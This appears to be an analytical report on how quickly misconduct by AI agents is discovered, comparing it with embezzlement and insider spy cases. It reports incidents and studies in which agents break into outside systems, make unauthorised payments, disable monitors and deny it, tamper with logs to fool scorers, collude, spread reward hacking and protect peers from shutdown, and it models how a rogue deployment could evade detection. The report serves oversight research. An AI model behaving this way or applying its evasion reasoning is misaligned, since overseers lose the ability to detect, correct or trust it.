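The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page, and that the agents tried to hide from the people limiting their communication. The activity lasted about two months and stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, which suggests that the company had found out and intervened.

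The public learned of the case in September from the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it had not disclosed the case because it resembled ones it had already shared. Nightingale and others then searched for other traces, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission.

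The moderators noticed within weeks. They could delete pages, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down. A volunteer moderator faced with thousands of strange posts may also not know whom to contact, unlike a supplier who spots a false invoice and can call the company's owner.

### Finding old incidents by looking again

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs and began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding runs where Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration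 had left a connection open.

In one incident, four runs attacked the same company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything. The repository's automatic security had removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the damage but apparently led nobody back to Claude.

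Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the first review had missed the batch of records that included the break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

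Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The searchers also knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

Most of the 19 cases in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. For example, on 26 June a model being tested made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and OpenAI didn't find out until September.

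The Hugging Face breach led people to search AI companies' records that nobody had searched properly before, and they found old misconduct. Something similar happened to Arthur Andersen's clients after the firm collapsed. A count of AI incidents by date of discovery would show a surge from late July onwards, even if agents had behaved no worse than in spring.

In the simple model, discovery ends a scheme. But each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of work and had ended long before Anthropic found it. Finding the runs after one month instead of seven would have allowed earlier warnings to the victims, but only a check that worked within hours could have stopped any of the actions.

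Other organisations have complained about late warnings. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police received the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

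### Which agents were hiding anything?

An act can stay hidden because the agent conceals it or because nobody looks. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. It was mainly concerned about recklessness and biased reasoning, such as when Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet.

That finding covers what the models did during the runs. When Anthropic later asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model was more willing to acknowledge it if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Its candour therefore seems less dependable, even though it had not tampered with the original evidence.

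The wallet payment was also fairly open. The model's written reasoning considered whether it had permission and whether the payment was ethical, and then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Anyone reading that record in June could have seen the problem. In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after repeatedly questioning the ethics of doing so. An automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. (OpenAI did not name the website, so this may be the Medicare breach under another description.)

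Some other agents did deceive people or checks. In October an agent built on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor during a coding job and then told the programmer it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes this case and another agent switching off security alerts three days earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the false denial.

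OpenAI has not established whether these agents were trying to evade oversight or following routine instructions too eagerly. The denial was false either way, but the embezzlement cases are a weaker guide if the agents were only over-eager. Such an agent may disable one check by accident and leave several others running, whereas an embezzler who fears exposure will plan around every check.

The Hugging Face agents had yet another motive, which was to pass a test. According to Greenblatt, they worked for days on ways to make the test's scoring program accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs as part of that. They were trying to deceive the scorer rather than hide a break-in from security staff, but altered logs would hamper both the scorer and the staff.

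The clearest deception of people occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in that test, unlike in Anthropic's incidents, and took unauthorised actions. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

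Among these cases, the concealed ones came to light faster than several of the open ones. OpenAI disclosed the false denial within two weeks, while the January break-in was in Anthropic's records for seven months before it came to light. This is poor evidence that concealment fails, because the false denial would be missing from the table if the programmer had believed the agent and nobody had checked. An open act stays in the records, where somebody can still find it later.

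METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the July breaches came to light, has the same limitation. METR scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do. It found 25 incidents with both. The agent had not effectively erased the evidence in any of them, but an agent that did so would be unlikely to get onto the list.

### OpenAI's watch on its own coding agents

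OpenAI was already doing extensive monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. In March 2026 it reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, reviewed its employees' use of coding agents. The monitor had access to the whole session, including the agent's actions and written reasoning. Less than 0.1% of this internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, went unmonitored.

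The monitor flagged agents that disguised commands, worked around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet. It passed its more serious alerts to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said it had not yet seen sabotage or scheming, and that the agents generally seemed too eager to finish the user's task.

The programme's 99.9% coverage applied only to coding work by OpenAI's staff. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach were in training and testing, so the programme could miss them entirely without that figure changing.

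AiNews reports that the programme had reviewed tens of millions of sessions, and that even the most common kinds of flag each made up less than 1% of traffic. But 1% of ten million sessions is still 100,000, so much depends on how well the monitor ranks its alerts.

OpenAI said the monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, plus others. This is a useful but fairly easy test, because it covers only misconduct obvious enough for a busy programmer to notice. The monitor and the agents also came from the same family of models, and models tend to share errors. OpenAI's researchers said they also used older models as monitors, which might catch some of what the newest one missed.

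By October, OpenAI had blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and had extended its misalignment monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. That month, METR reported that testers from METR and Redwood Research had found gaps in the monitoring system OpenAI used in July. OpenAI reported several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

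OpenAI now also offers misalignment monitoring to outside developers. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for them, warns that the service can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for important actions.

Anthropic tested its defences more directly by running newer monitors on its past incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. They missed it because the model's own reasoning misled them.

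### What users catch and post

Companies can search their own records, but most people who work with agents are customers. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for misconduct in those customers' posts on X (formerly Twitter). They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or alarm and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation.

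The search returned 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these for evidence of scheming, with 9 as the highest possible score. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

Scheming here means the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, though the 698 cases also include "scheming-related" behaviour that was misaligned but not covert. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Another admitted inventing the results of financial tests it had never run.

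Most of the evidence is modest. Of the incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which meant that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the credibility was in doubt. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. On 52 trial posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, so the scoring seems reasonably sound, though a convincing fake screenshot could still be accepted as real.

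The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start to 319 at the end. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and the number of negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the whole rise.

The count could have risen without agents becoming more likely to misbehave. It depends on how many people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, how often users notice, and how many of those users post evidence. If use had doubled and users had become about two and a half times as likely to notice and post a case, the count would have risen 4.9-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or greater attention could have caused the trend.

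The posts do show how people discover an agent's deceptions. One agent pretended to be a different company's model for seven hours before it confessed. The chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and human teams that did not exist, and admitted the truth when confronted. In both cases the person being deceived was in the conversation and eventually had reason to doubt what the agent said, much like a customer who notices a missing payment on a bank statement.

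Users wouldn't have posted about deceptions they never suspected. Most posts also don't include when the behaviour began, so the collection can't be used to estimate a hazard rate, even for the deceptions that users uncovered.

### Did the larger incidents surface sooner?

At first glance, size seems to have sped up discovery. OpenAI took ten days to identify a breach involving about 1,200 agents, but two to three months to find a single agent's use of a cryptocurrency wallet.

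Those two cases allow an estimate of the scaling exponent, β. Suppose OpenAI found the wallet payment in mid-September, about 80 days after it happened. If the number of agents is a fair measure of scale, a 1,200-fold increase in scale made discovery eight times as fast, so β is about 0.3. But if the larger incident began with the first note on the message board on 12 May, discovery took 68 days, and β falls to 0.02.

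The estimate of β also depends on which small incident is used. OpenAI learned of the agent that removed its monitor within 14 days. Comparing that case with the ten-day figure for Hugging Face gives a β of at most 0.05. The monitoring changed between June and October, so the parameter *a* probably changed too.

Anthropic's cases are also poor evidence of how size affects discovery. It found three of them within a day of starting to look, so the time each took to discover depends almost entirely on when it happened. An incident in April took about three months and one in early July would have taken about three weeks, whatever their sizes. The date of OpenAI's announcement affected these times more than anything the agents did.

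Recent incidents also look quicker to detect than they really are. A list published in mid-October can include an incident from 6 October only if somebody found it within days, so it leaves out any from the same week that take seven months to find. OpenAI's wider monitoring may well have shortened the delays, but the October cases would look fast even if it hadn't.

The companies' choices about what to publish could distort the comparison further. Suppose a company finds half of its incidents, large and small, within a day and the rest after three months. If it reports every large incident but leaves out the small ones it found quickly because it regards them as routine bugs, large incidents will seem to surface much sooner, even though size makes no difference. OpenAI's silence about the wiki shows that the published list depends on such judgements, and twelve incidents are far too few to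 correct for them.

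## Which parts of the human record carry over to AI agents?

An embezzler and a misaligned AI agent can both misuse access that somebody gave them, but they differ in ways that change the odds of discovery. For example, a log may preserve an agent's written reasoning, while investigators have no such record of what the embezzler Rita Crundwell was thinking. But an agent may also be harder to catch in some ways, because it has no use for luxuries that could arouse suspicion, such as Crundwell's 400 show horses.

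### The insider comparison

Apollo Research defines an insider by authorised access and by actions that can damage national security, whether deliberate or not. Access includes a "special understanding" of the organisation, which helps an insider exploit its weaknesses. AI models increasingly fit this definition. The US military now runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Yet most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

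The memorandum lists six human cases. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for foreign governments. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave secret files to news outlets. Harold Martin, a contractor, kept classified material at home and in a car. Terry Childs, a network engineer, locked San Francisco officials out of part of the city's network.

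These people did serious damage with ordinary permissions, which supports the point about access. But they are a poor guide to how long an agent could stay hidden. A lockout or a leak to a newspaper is obvious once it happens. Only the two spies and Martin had to conceal what they were doing for long, as an embezzler does, and we know about all three because they were eventually caught.

Apollo Research recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously so that someone can block misconduct promptly, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring. In the simple model, better monitoring raises *a*. The extra controls limit the scale of the misconduct, so they would help even if nobody noticed it.

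### Insiders who shape what their overseers see

Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a trusted subject who understands the checks can shape what they find. Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence, the part of the bureau that looks for spies. The FBI identified him with evidence from a Russian source, after its routine monitoring had failed. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, rose to run the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. There he could see what his colleagues suspected, including doubts that were just beginning to surface.

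An AI agent that summarises reports decides what the analyst reads, so it can start in a position similar to the one Philby reached after years of promotions. Graves is mainly concerned about distorted intelligence assessments, but the argument applies just as well to evidence of the agent's own misconduct. An agent that summarised such evidence would control the checks on itself, as Crundwell and Sachdeva did.

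Something close to this happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Greenblatt and two METR researchers had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the important parts. About 5% of the agents in the breach ran on the same model. Sol's summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review, and one did not explicitly describe an agent's actions as malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

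An agent in this position has a lower hazard. It probably also has a lower β, because if it can leave one incriminating item out of a summary, it can probably leave out a hundred. It loses this protection when somebody else reads the original records.

### Fuller records, and a suspect that investigators can copy

The original records are unusually good. Greenblatt's transcripts covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. They contained the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, whereas an auditor who finds a forged invoice rarely has a record of what the forger was thinking.

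Agents had created false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents created them to fool the test's scoring program and made no apparent attempt to alter their written reasoning. An agent trying to deceive people might be more thorough.

Investigators can also run the same agent many times. If an agent misbehaves in one out of 50 runs of a particular situation, a company that runs 200 copies through it has a 98% chance of seeing the misconduct at least once, provided the copies don't recognise the test and behave better. An employer who watches a human clerk with the same rate of misconduct handle the situation once will probably see nothing wrong.

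Graves points out that researchers can also pause and interrogate an agent, and can partly translate its internal activity into words. Anthropic did this with a model that was cheating at a training task and found signs that it was considering how to avoid detection. Polygraphs don't give investigators comparable access to a person's thoughts, and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed his.

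All of this raises the chance of discovery only if someone investigates. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so Greenblatt's team could not question it.

### No new car and no holiday

Ames lived far beyond his CIA salary, and a financial investigation helped to catch him. An agent has no personal spending to investigate. If it diverts money or computing power, the only traces are in the accounts and logs, where the diversion may look like ordinary use. That lowers the chance of discovery, though perhaps not by much, because Ames's colleagues missed the signs or explained them away for years, as Dixon's residents did with Crundwell's horses.

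Holidays can expose theft because a stand-in may notice what the thief has hidden, as Dixon's city clerk did while covering for the comptroller. An AI agent never needs a day off, but a company can replace it for an afternoon more easily than it can send a comptroller on leave.

But the replacement has to be independent of the agent it replaces. In the Hugging Face case, an agent running low on its computing budget passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. A copy of the same model that inherits its predecessor's notes is unlikely to expose it. A different model, with no access to those notes, would be closer to the clerk who exposed Crundwell.

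### A year's work in two days

The human data give the hazard of discovery per month, which works for comparing people because they work at fairly similar speeds. Agents' speeds vary more, and an agent that speeds up commits more acts each month, so its hazard per month can rise even while its hazard per act falls.

Suppose a bookkeeper makes 20 false entries a month for a year, or 240 in total. Each entry has a 0.1% chance of exposing the fraud. Each month there is also a 3% chance that something unrelated to the number of entries, such as a manager's review, exposes it. An AI agent makes the same 240 entries in two days.

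| | Bookkeeper | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | 240 | 240 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 2 days |
| Hazard per month | 5% | About 73 times as high |
| Hazard per entry | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Chance of discovery before the last entry | 45% | 22% |

The agent is far more likely than the bookkeeper to be discovered in any given hour, but about half as likely to be discovered before it finishes, because it avoids almost all of the risk that builds up over calendar time. Comparing the two hazards gives a β of about 0.8, so working faster lowers the overall risk of discovery.

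Annual audits, monthly reconciliations and colleagues who slowly become suspicious are less effective against a fast agent, but automatic checks on each entry work just as well. A company that replaces its clerks with agents and keeps its old audit schedule has therefore weakened its controls, even if every audit is as thorough as before.

### Do copies keep a secret better than people?

Grimes's assumption that each conspirator decides independently whether to talk is even more doubtful for copies of one AI model than for colleagues.

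If 100 conspirators each have a 1% chance of talking this month and decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them talks. If they are instead copies with the same disposition, and there is a 1% chance that this disposition leads them to talk, either all 100 talk or none do. Each member is still 1% likely to talk, but the chance that the secret comes out falls from 63% to 1%.

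Real copies fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls individual agents "low variance" and warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be the same model.

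Similar agents also need less communication to collude. A human cartel usually needs meetings or messages, which investigators can find. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents began colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Copies are also cheap to recruit as accomplices, because they don't expect a share of the money. In the Hugging Face breach, where about 95% of the agents ran on one model, over 90% of the 533 agents then active quickly joined the attack. They recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

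The same similarity helps investigators once they have found one copy, whereas an employer who catches one dishonest bookkeeper learns almost nothing about the bookkeeper at the next branch. A single search for the name that one copy gave its code would have turned up the other 17. A company can also ask every copy the same question, or shut them all down together.

Copies may therefore have a lower hazard until the first discovery and a much higher one afterwards. In the workplace data, the hazard seems to fall with age partly because careless thieves are caught first. That pattern may be weaker among copies, because a hundred copies with the same task are about equally careful and early discoveries would do less to remove the careless ones.

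### Cheating that spreads

Misconduct among AI agents may spread to any agent that happens to see it, whereas human embezzlers can choose accomplices for their discretion. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents across six leading models, though one OpenAI model accounted for about four-fifths of the agents.

Each agent had to write a short program and check it against a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

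Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, apparently because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

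Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. In the simple model, discovery ends a scheme, but here the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where later agents could see how they were done.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheat. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. (The experiments that changed only a label are stronger evidence of cause, because Vaid did not choose at random which neighbours would cheat, apart from the planted one.)

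Warnings helped, especially early ones. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated in a team that had seen an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

These experiments measure how misconduct spreads. They involved little secrecy, because every teammate could open the record that contained the cheats. Vaid did not test whether agents would hide cheats from a human, or how long a human would take to notice them. The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

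If misconduct among AI agents spreads through a shared record, everyone who reads it could report the scheme as well as join it. Such a scheme is closer to that of an employer who needs the whole workforce to lie about its wages than to that of three embezzlers who picked one another. The risk of discovery should therefore rise as the scheme grows, unless all the readers are inclined to stay silent.

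### Will agents report one another?

Whether AI agents stay silent seems to depend mostly on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) teamed three copies of a model with a scripted fourth member and gave them similar impossible coding tasks. In a third of the teams, the fourth member said in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did.

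Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about this teammate in 90–97% of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87%. The other five models did so in 0–20%. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its silence is not evidence for or against loyalty. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made little difference: 31% reported the teammate when told this, compared with 29% otherwise.

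Across all seven models, 30% of agents reported the cheat. If ten agents each had an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that none would is about 3%. But if a company picks one of the seven models at random and runs ten copies of it, the chance that none reports the cheat is at least 38%, because the five models that reported least did so only 6% of the time on average.

Mixing models makes it much more likely that at least one agent will report wrongdoing. Ten copies of a model that each report 6% of the time would all stay silent in 54% of cases. Replacing one of them with an agent that reports 90% of the time would cut that to about 6%. Adding a hundred copies of a model that never reports would not reduce it at all.

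Agents may be less willing to report when the consequences for the other agent are serious. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models in situations where another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect it without being told to, for example by giving misleading answers or interfering with the shutdown. Rates of this behavior reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative. The researchers cautioned that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026).

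The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different versions of Claude and the cheating teammate in the coding experiment faced no stated punishment. But if agents report small offences and protect one another from shutdown, their reports would become less useful as the misconduct became more serious. Human whistleblowers who receive a share of the recovered money, by contrast, gain more from reporting larger frauds. An experiment could test whether agents behave this way by varying what happens to a reported teammate.

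### Confessions on request

Human wrongdoers rarely turn themselves in, which is understandable when the reward is prison. Developers can change the reward for an AI model.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its main answer with a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and an admission never reduces the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

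In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the share of its misconduct that it failed to confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, and that most failures to confess came from genuine confusion about what the instructions required.

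The model's confessions also stayed honest under some flawed training. When OpenAI used a weak grader that the model could fool, the model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%. Training a model to admit small mistakes may also make it more candid about serious ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises other work in which models trained to admit small factual mistakes also admitted to hidden misaligned aims.

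Confession, one of the rarest ways of exposing human fraud, could thus become a common one for AI. A grader can easily check a model's admission that it faked a result, because the admission shows where to look. But to check a report that all is well, the grader has to inspect everything, and training will reward a false report whenever the inspection fails. A model that is good at predicting which lies will pass might learn to confess only when it expects to be caught.

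Asking more copies of the model would not help, because every copy would have the same gap. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and has not yet trained with it at large scale.

### Must an AI scheme keep growing?

A Ponzi scheme has to grow because it repays earlier investors with money from new ones, but an embezzler can stop at any time and hope that nobody checks the old records. Most agents are more like the embezzler. An agent that has made an unauthorised payment or copied some files has no earlier investors to repay. One that ran on rented computers would have bills, but it could pay steady bills without increasing its income.

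Many agents face a different problem because their runs end. To continue a scheme beyond one run, an agent has to leave instructions for a successor, and somebody might read them. A human embezzler who keeps the same job for twenty years doesn't face this risk. If each run lasts three days, a scheme that continues for a year needs about 120 handovers. With a 1% chance of exposure at each one, the chance of discovery within the year is 70%, even if the scheme never grows.

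One agent also may not be able to stop a scheme that others have joined. The Hugging Face agents developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing one another's plans, but sometimes ignored them. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread even though the agent planted to cheat gained nothing when others copied it. A scheme among agents may therefore grow even when growth is unnecessary and staying small would have kept it hidden for longer.

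### The patterns side by side

The last column assumes that somebody examines the agents' records at least occasionally.

| Pattern in the human record | For AI agents | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own checks protects a scheme | Carries over | Lower where agents summarise or review evidence about themselves or their copies |
| Records outside the wrongdoer's control expose it | Carries over, and may be stronger | Higher, because logs can include reasoning and investigators can rerun the agent |
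| Lifestyle gives wrongdoers away | Weakens | Slightly lower |
| Absence exposes a scheme | Weakens, unless a different model stands in | Lower |
| Monthly and yearly checks catch long schemes | Weakens | Higher per month, lower per act |
| Each accomplice adds a separate risk of a leak | Weakens among copies | Lower before the first discovery, higher after it |
| Accomplices want a share | Reverses in the Hugging Face case, where agents made sacrifices for the group | Unclear, because recruits are cheaper but leave more records |
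| Careless wrongdoers are caught first | Weakens among copies | Falls less with age |
| Discovery ends the scheme | Weakens if the method stays visible to other agents | No change for the first act, but new acts may follow |
| Wrongdoers rarely confess | Could reverse with training | Higher, except for acts the model has learned to deny |
| Ponzi schemes must grow | Mostly does not apply, though long schemes need successors | Higher with each handover |

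## How far could a misaligned agent expand before it is found?

An embezzler has to recruit helpers one at a time, while an AI agent with access to enough computing power could start a hundred copies of itself in an afternoon. Each additional copy could add to the harm but could also expose the others. METR's Frontier Risk Report is the best outside assessment so far of how such a group would fare inside the companies that build the most capable models.

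### What METR found inside four companies

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked each what it was willing to make public, and then wrote the joint report. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

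The agents had some of the skills they would need to expand. According to METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026*, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would need to grow unnoticed.

The evidence on motive was mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that oversteps to finish a task has little reason to keep expanding afterwards.

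The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and an agent could disable or fool them. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and got past the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR thought the companies' best models would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the researcher did, because they can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

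METR therefore judged that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply when the company is already looking for a rogue deployment. How long a small deployment would last before anyone suspected it depends instead on the hazard rate.

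The exercise covered only these four developers and left out customers' agents. METR also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers therefore can't tell how far the weakest company's oversight fell below the average, which matters because weak oversight at one company is enough for a rogue deployment.

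METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and expected rogue deployments to be more robust by then. No second edition seems to have appeared by early December.

### A thousand agent-days

An agent-day is one agent running for one day. Suppose each unauthorised agent-day has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing the whole deployment. Nobody has measured the real figure, so this and the other inputs below are illustrative.

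If each agent-day carries an independent 0.1% chance of discovery, the chance of staying hidden is 37% for 1,000 agent-days and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. If there is also a 10% chance that a common blind spot covers everything the agents do, the chance for 1,000 agent-days rises only to 43%, but the chance for 10,000 rises to 10%.

In these calculations the hazard rises in proportion to the number of agents, so the scaling exponent β is 1. If β were 0, a group of any size would face a 1-in-1,000 chance of discovery each day. This could happen if the agents could be discovered only through one account they all shared. The table shows the chance that a group of 100 agents stays hidden.

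| Agent-days | Time taken | β = 1 | β = 1, 10% chance of a blind spot | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 90% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 37% | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 days | Under 0.01% | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 days | Practically 0 | 10% | Under 0.01% | 37% |

A real deployment would probably start small and grow. If β is 1, it gets through 1,000 agent-days on average before somebody discovers it, whether it grows quickly or slowly. But a fast-growing group packs most of those agent-days into its last few days, so it is larger when discovery comes. If one agent's group doubles every d days, its average size at discovery is

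1 + 1,000 × (ln 2)/d.

That is about 100 agents if the group doubles every week, and about 700 if it doubles every day.

If β is 0, detection hardly limits growth. A group that doubled weekly would have about 20,000 agents after 100 days, and a 90% chance that nobody had noticed. It would probably run short of computing power before it was found. Detection also hardly limits a group inside a blind spot, unless growth pushes the group onto systems that the blind spot doesn't cover, as when Walters's niece had to take a stolen refund cheque to a new bank.

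### How much hidden activity does the harm require?

An agent might do some kinds of harm with hardly any hidden activity, such as deleting irreplaceable data in one act. Slowly corrupting a company's safety research or building up a large unauthorised population of agents would take more. The next table shows the chance of completing each one undiscovered, using the same illustrative odds.

| Harm | Assumed activity | β = 1 | β = 1, 10% chance of a blind spot | β = 0 |
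|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive act | 1 agent for 1 day | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Slow corruption of work | 1 agent for a year | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| Large unauthorised population | 1,000 agents for 30 days | Practically 0 | 10% | 97% |

If β is 1, the risk of discovery is a strong defence against the large population but does little to stop a single act by a lone saboteur. If β is 0, the population is less likely to be found than the saboteur because it needs less time.

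The single act would still be a problem even if it were much easier to detect. An act with a 20% chance of setting off an alarm succeeds unnoticed 80% of the time, and when the alarm does sound, the damage may already be done. A company therefore has to prevent such acts, for example by requiring a person's approval before an agent can delete anything important.

Some single acts take effect later, which gives overseers more time to discover them. An agent might need only minutes to plant a flaw in code that a future model will use. If reviewers then have a 5% chance of spotting the flaw each month, it has a 54% chance of going unnoticed for a year.

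Slow corruption is harder to spot because each act can pass for a mistake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. An agent could also sandbag, or deliberately do worse work than it could.

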